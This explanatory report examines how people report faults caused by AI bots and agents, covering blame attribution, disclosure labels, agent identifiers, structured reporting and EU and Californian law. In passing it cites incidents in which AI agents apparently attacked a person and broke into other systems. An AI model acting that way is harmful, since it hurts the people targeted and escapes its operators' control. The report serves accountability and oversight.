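People seem to like knowing that they can report problems. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reacted well to statements that they could flag wrong or harmful results, and less well to warnings that AI makes mistakes. People who like such a reminder may not act on it, but companies could add one cheaply.

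### Whether blaming a person changes what people report

An experiment could test whether people complain more when they blame a troll than when they blame a machine. Researchers would show everyone the same faulty post, tell half that a person wrote it and half that a program did, and record who reported it and to whom. No published experiment seems to have done this, although one in another field could easily have been missed.

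The closest evidence on whether people report a bot's insults comes from a study of restaurant bills. In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, 128 people imagined receiving a bill with a mistake in their favour. They were less willing to report the mistake if an AI system had made it than if a waitress had, and the difference was due to guilt. But guilt is unlikely to matter when a bot has insulted someone, because the person who stays silent gains nothing from the mistake.

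Anger is more relevant to insults. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. If outrage leads people to complain, those who wrongly blame a person may complain more, as Cursor's customers perhaps did. But the study measured feelings and opinions about discrimination, and outraged people don't always report anything.

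Research on whistleblowing provides similarly tentative evidence. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a review, lists 14 studies of how the seriousness of wrongdoing affects people's willingness to report it, and all 14 found that people were more willing to report serious wrongdoing. A reader who thinks an insult was deliberate will probably take it more seriously than one who blames broken software, and so may be more willing to report it. However, whistleblowers usually report on organisations they know well, and these studies measured intentions to report rather than actual reports.

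More reports would not help much if they went to the wrong place. In the worked example, suppose that people who blame a person report 70% of the faults they notice instead of 50%, but only 5% of their reports reach someone who can repair the software. The 360 faults they misread would then produce 252 reports, of which about 13 would reach such a person, compared with 54 at the original rates.

### Labels

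A disclosure label marks an account or a post as a machine's, which helps only with recognition. Weibo users knew from the label that Comment Robert was a bot, but the label gave them no one to complain to. In the worked example, a label that everyone saw and believed would raise the number of faults that get through from 36 to 90.

Labels could help with innocent faults even if every dishonest operator left them off. Those faults come from machines like a model that answers pruning questions on a gardening forum, and whoever connected it has little reason to hide it. The usual objection is that operators can leave labels off, and those who want to deceive people certainly will, as Yannic Kilcher did on 4chan.

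Labels could also make the mistakes they don't prevent harder to correct. Readers used to seeing labels on bots may assume that any unlabeled account belongs to a person. People can also forge a label, or claim to be a machine, as some apparently did on Moltbook.

### Identifiers for agents

Shambaugh could not have learned from a label whose agent had attacked him. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an *agent identifier*, which shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. A unique identifier could link an agent's act to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

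*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people find information about other planes of the same type. A company could use the identifier to find the session that went wrong and check whether others had the same problem.

On the gardening forum, the reply about bus timetables would carry an identifier that the moderator could copy into a complaint. The company running the agent would use it to look up the session, read the agent's instructions, and either stop the agent or contact its operator. The moderator wouldn't have to decide whether anyone meant to offend, because the company could investigate that with records the moderator doesn't have.

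*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent may create other agents and divide a task among them. Identifiers could link the new agents' actions to the original agent and make it possible to restrict one agent causing harm without blocking the others.

The OpenAI server name that Hugging Face found after its systems were broken into was an accidental and ambiguous identifier. If OpenAI had deliberately attached an identifier with an address for complaints, it might have shown sooner who was responsible, but only if the agents had kept it while they broke into other systems.

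Identifiers also threaten anonymity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Someone who uses an agent to ask about an illness or criticise a government might have good reason to fear this. *Visibility into AI Agents* envisages identifiers that only certain parties could see. A moderator might see a number that only the company could match to a customer, much as most people can read a car's number plate but can't look up its owner. This would protect users from strangers, but not from the company or a court that ordered it to name them.

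Attackers could steal identifiers too. A complaint would then reach the wrong operator, who would have to explain that somebody else's agent had caused the damage. This new form of misattribution would be persuasive because people would trust the identifier more than a reader's guess.

It is also unclear how a forum could require identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that services dealing only with agents could require them, but that others would find this harder. A gardening forum has to admit people, who have no agent identifier, so an agent without one can pass as a person. MJ Rathbun would probably have had an identifier only if its anonymous operator had chosen to give it one. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where AI systems could have a large impact, for instance by making payments or contacting real people, and this would surely cover a form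 for murder witnesses.

### Reports that engineers can use

A complaint that reaches the right company can still be too vague to help. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a form that asked users why they found an AI system's output harmful and whom it harmed. Of 45 users, 31 said the form's structure helped them explain themselves or understand the harm. The practitioners who read the reports said the reports were useful for understanding why users objected.

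Other participants checked whether the reports made sense. On average, about 80% said they could see why the reporter thought the behaviour harmful. For a few reports, most checkers couldn't, although everyone on the research team could. *WeAudit* suggests that these reporters may have come from marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. A company that dismissed every complaint its staff found puzzling might therefore lose some of the most informative ones. Gupta's complaint, which was accurate, also puzzled Microsoft's representative.

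Pooling reports would make patterns easier to see. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from many people about the same AI system, modeled on existing systems for vaccines and aviation. An engineer can learn very little from one remark about bus timetables, but 50 similar remarks from different forums would suggest a common cause. Pooling could also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for.

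However, the proposal is for people who believe that a specific AI system has harmed them. Someone who blames a troll won't send such a report. A form meant to reach that person would have to start with what happened, where and when, and let someone with access to the records determine the cause. The vaccine reporting system in the United States is a little like this because people can report an illness after a vaccination without showing that the vaccine caused it. But those patients know that they were vaccinated, while a forum reader may not know that a machine was involved.

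An open form will attract unfair reports as well as useful ones. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) found that users tend to favour their own side when they report abuse. In one experiment, 320 Americans, half of whom believed that humans are changing the climate, decided whether to flag comments aimed at climate activists or at people who reject human-made climate change. People also accuse political opponents of being bots, so asking users whether a machine was involved won't remove the bias. Asking for links and times is more useful, because staff can check them whatever the reporter's motive.

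### The law in December 2026

Two European rules and two Californian ones cover parts of this process:

| Law | Who has the duty | Whom they must inform | Can a member of the public start the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly companies that provide AI systems | People who deal with the system or see its output | It doesn't set up a reporting process |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A national authority | No, but anyone can complain separately about a breach of the Act |
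| California's bot-disclosure law | People who use bots to mislead others for a sale or a vote | The person dealing with the bot | It doesn't set up a reporting process |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |

Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the marking rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December. The extra time didn't cover the duty to inform people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

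By December, text from a commercial model should carry a mark even when somebody else's bot posts it on a forum. Readers won't see the mark unless the forum runs software that looks for it, and rewriting the text may remove it. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to report a fault. It could help a reader recognise a machine, but the reader would still have to find out where to complain.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. "High-risk" covers systems for uses such as hiring and policing, so a bot that chats on a gardening forum would not normally count.

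Even for high-risk systems, most of the rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the obligations for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those for hiring and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk obligations, so lawyers could argue that its date did not move. In practice, companies may not have to report much under it until the other rules apply.

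A member of the public can't file an Article 73 report. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. But showing that a company broke the Act is much harder than showing that a program did something strange, and a person who thinks a troll was responsible has no reason to try.

California's older and narrower bot-disclosure law, as passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law covers only this kind of deception, so it wouldn't apply to a bot that was openly identified as one and insulted someone by mistake. It also doesn't require anyone to report faults.

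SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does let the public report a "critical safety incident". They can do so confidentially through a website run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models, must tell the office about such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority (Mayer Brown, 2025).

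The public can use this website only for very serious events. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Some critical safety incidents fall below that threshold, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. But none of the faults on Weibo or in Cursor's emails is nearly serious enough to report there, and neither is a false tip that no detective read.

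Reporters also need to know a good deal to complete the form. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with a developer's internal use of a frontier model. Hugging Face couldn't have answered that last question when it announced its break-in, though the correct answer would have pointed to the cause. A form that accepted "don't know" would be more useful to outsiders.

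People who report an incident may never learn what came of it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the authorities may share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing a company's report with what they saw. Starting in 2027, the office that receives the reports will produce its own report on the incidents submitted by developers and the public (CalMatters, 2025).
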